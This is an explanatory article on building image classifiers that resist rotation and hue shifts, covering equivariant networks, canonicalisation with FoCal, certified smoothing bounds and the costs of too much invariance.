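The guarantee covers only the rotations built into the design. At 45 degrees the pixels no longer land on the grid, and a four-copy network has no matching detector. Even at 90 degrees, subsampling can break the symmetry if the rotation doesn't map the positions a layer keeps onto one another. *You can't have it all* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) notes that such networks still need augmentation to handle arbitrary angles, but less of it than ordinary ones. With random rotations in training, they come very close to full invariance. The tests used handwritten digits, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet,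 a reduced version of ImageNet, so they don't show how much accuracy the networks would keep on the full 1,000 classes.

### Detectors that come in three hues

The same construction works for a hue shift of one third, which moves the red value to green, green to blue and blue to red. The network makes three copies of each first-layer detector by cycling its colour weights. The detector with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), used earlier to show the effect of a colour filter, then gives these responses:

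| Pixel | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), hue shifted by one third | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The three responses change order, but their maximum stays the same. A designer can get finer steps by rotating the colour weights about the grey axis, where red, green and blue are equal. This rotation matches the usual hue shift exactly only at turns of one or two thirds of the colour wheel, and some rotated colours fall outside the range a pixel can hold.

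Such a network is protected against hue shifts but not against colour filters in general. Greyscale, a magenta overlay and a brightness curve change colours in ways other than shifting their hue, so they don't simply swap the copies.

### A design for shifts doesn't help with rotation

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues claim that building invariance into a network's design is better than relying on augmentation alone, though the benefit they show is specific to shifts. In a VGG-16 tested on 160 ImageNet classes, averaging each detector's responses over all positions nearly halved the accuracy lost to shifts.

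As a control, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated the pictures by up to 20 degrees. Every version lost accuracy steadily as the angle grew, and the averaging didn't help. The original VGG-16 and a version that kept the positions of its features did best, with over 62% accuracy at 20 degrees, while the version that had handled shifts best did worst.

Averaging discards where a detector responded, but rotation changes which detectors respond. The original layout may even carry useful information about a tilted object. The classification results compare the original network only with its modified versions, so they don't test the claim about augmentation.

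### Finding the most typical version first

Another approach, canonicalisation, is to convert every version of a picture into one standard version before classifying it, leaving the classifier unchanged. Tuggener and colleagues did a simple form of this when they straightened their photographed prints.

The difficulty is to find the standard version without knowing how someone changed the picture. One solution is to give every candidate a score, called its energy, and choose the lowest:

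$$h(x) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min} \; E(t(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of allowed transformations and $E$ is the energy, which should be low for ordinary-looking pictures. The table gives invented energies for one photograph, received once upright and once upside down.

| Turn tried | Energy if received upright | Energy if received upside down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 2 | 4 |
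| 90° | 5 | 6 |
| 180° | 4 | 2 |
| 270° | 6 | 5 |

Both columns contain the same four pictures in a different order, so the program picks the same picture each time. The classifier then receives the same input and gives the same label, even if neither the classifier nor the energy function is itself invariant. This works only if every transformation can be undone. Quarter turns and hue shifts that clip no colour values meet that condition, but greyscale conversion doesn't.

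The search guarantees a consistent label, but whether that label is correct also depends on the energy. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, FoCal, that computes the energy by adding terms from two large pretrained models. The first term comes from CLIP and is low when the picture matches one category on a list much better than it matches the average category. The second comes from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise. FoCal adds noise to the candidate, uses Stable Diffusion to predict that noise, and measures the error. Stable Diffusion was trained on ordinary pictures, so a small error suggests that the candidate is ordinary.

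For rotation, FoCal can try eight angles around the circle. Colour changes have two adjustable numbers in the tests, and trying a full grid of values would take too long, so FoCal uses Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a smooth surface to the energies measured so far, then tries the point with the greatest expected improvement. It usually finds a good setting in 50 to 100 attempts.

Singhal and colleagues report that FoCal made CLIP more robust to changes of colour, contrast and viewpoint, including on ImageNet-scale data. On in-plane rotations, it matched or beat an earlier canonicaliser trained specifically for rotation. The same program can therefore undo rotation and colour changes without retraining, but the user still has to specify which kind of change to search over.

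FoCal needs a lot of computation. Each attempt takes one run of a large CLIP model and usually five to ten runs of Stable Diffusion, so a search of 50 to 100 attempts takes 250 to 1,000 diffusion runs. Worst-of-ten training also needs a lot of computation, but only once, while FoCal repeats its search for every photograph.

The CLIP term could also favour the wrong version of a picture, because it rewards strong resemblance to any category, and a network can score a wrong category highly. Inception-v3, for example, confidently labelled a turned school bus "punching bag". The Stable Diffusion term should help, because it scores the picture's general appearance regardless of category.

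### A guaranteed range of angles

None of the tests above proves that a classifier keeps its label at every angle between the ones tried. Certified smoothing can do so within a limited range. It resembles the vote, but draws the angles from a bell curve, the normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network gives label $A$ with probability $p_A$ above one half under these random turns, the majority label remains $A$ for every further rotation $\theta$ with

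$$|\theta| < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

Rotating the picture by $\theta$ moves the centre of the bell curve by $\theta$. The angles that give label $A$ hold a share $p_A$ of the original curve. In the worst case they all lie on the side that the curve is moving away from, and end at a boundary $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the old centre. Until the new centre reaches that boundary, more than half of the moved curve still lies over label $A$. With $\sigma = 15°$, the guaranteed ranges are:

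| Share of turned copies labelled $A$ | Guaranteed range either way |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 3.8° |
| 0.80 | 12.6° |
| 0.90 | 19.2° |
| 0.98 | 30.8° |

In practice the program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If 1,000 random turns all give the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which limits the range to 37 degrees. Reaching 180 degrees with the same sample would take a standard deviation of about 73 degrees and a network that already gives the same label at nearly every angle, so smoothing can certify a network's existing invariance but can't add much to it.

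The formula also assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by their sum. This is slightly false for real pictures because rotation involves interpolation and cuts off corners, so a strict guarantee must allow for the difference. Hue shifts do add up round the colour wheel, apart from rounding, and the same argument gives a guaranteed range of hue shifts. Both guarantees mean only that the label won't change, even if it is wrong.

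### Less protection against pixel noise

Kamath and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between robustness to random rotations and robustness to adversarial pixel noise. When they trained networks on wider ranges of rotation, adversarial noise changed the networks' answers more easily. Noise of at most 2 steps on the 255-step pixel scale changed more than half of the labels given by a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR10 with rotations of up to 180 degrees. Group-equivariant networks showed the same pattern.

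Conversely, networks trained against stronger noise gave a rotated picture the same label less often. When Kamath and colleagues trained a network on shifted pictures and then against noise, it lost some of the tolerance to shifts it had gained. The pattern appeared on digits, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet.

The paper also offers a proof, but it supports the claim less well than the experiments do. The proof uses an artificial data set in which one strong feature matches the label with probability $p$ and many faint features together reveal the label almost perfectly. The permitted noise can reverse all the faint features. An attacked example of one class then looks like an ordinary example of the other, except for the strong feature, so no classifier can have an accuracy above $p$ on both ordinary and attacked examples. The proof concludes that a noise-resistant classifier does no better than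 guessing on half-turned data, but it gets there by letting $p$ approach one half while accuracy under attack approaches 100%, and these two conditions can't hold together.

The trade-off matters most to someone who needs a classifier to withstand both rotation and adversarial noise. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has hardly any resistance to adversarial noise, so training it to handle rotation can't reduce that resistance much.

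### When orientation or colour is the answer

A network can also become too invariant. Suppose that training turns every handwritten digit by a random angle from the full circle and that a 9 is exactly a 6 upside down. The turned 6s and the turned 9s then form the same collection of pictures, so for any such picture $x$

$$P(6 \mid x) = P(9 \mid x)$$

if both digits are equally common. The best possible classifier is right half the time on them, even when they are upright. A group-equivariant network that averages over a half turn has the same problem, and so does canonicalisation, which would turn both digits into whichever has the lower energy. Kamath and colleagues measure how often a label stays the same after rotation, and by that measure a network that still reads an upside-down 6 as a 6 has succeeded.

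Limiting the range of rotations used in training keeps a 6 from becoming a 9. A digit tilted by up to 30 degrees is still clearly one or the other, and Engstrom and colleagues' augmentation improved accuracy on digits. But a network trained only within that range isn't trained on upside-down photographs. For ImageNet, using all angles is a safer choice, because rotation would turn hardly any of its classes into another.

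Colour helps separate some ImageNet classes, so a network trained to ignore hue loses one of the clearest differences between a lemon and an orange. It could still use colour to distinguish a red fox from a grey fox, since a hue shift leaves grey fur grey. Training only on greyscale copies would remove that difference too, so the network would have to rely on markings.

A designer can keep some hue information by letting the last layer use separate weights for the different hue copies instead of averaging them. The network can then tell lemons from oranges again, but a hue shift can also change its answer again. No choice of weights can both separate the two fruits by colour and ignore every hue shift, because a lemon with its hue shifted far enough has the colour of an orange. A network that ignores hue cannot use it as a cue on any photograph, including the great majority that are untinted.
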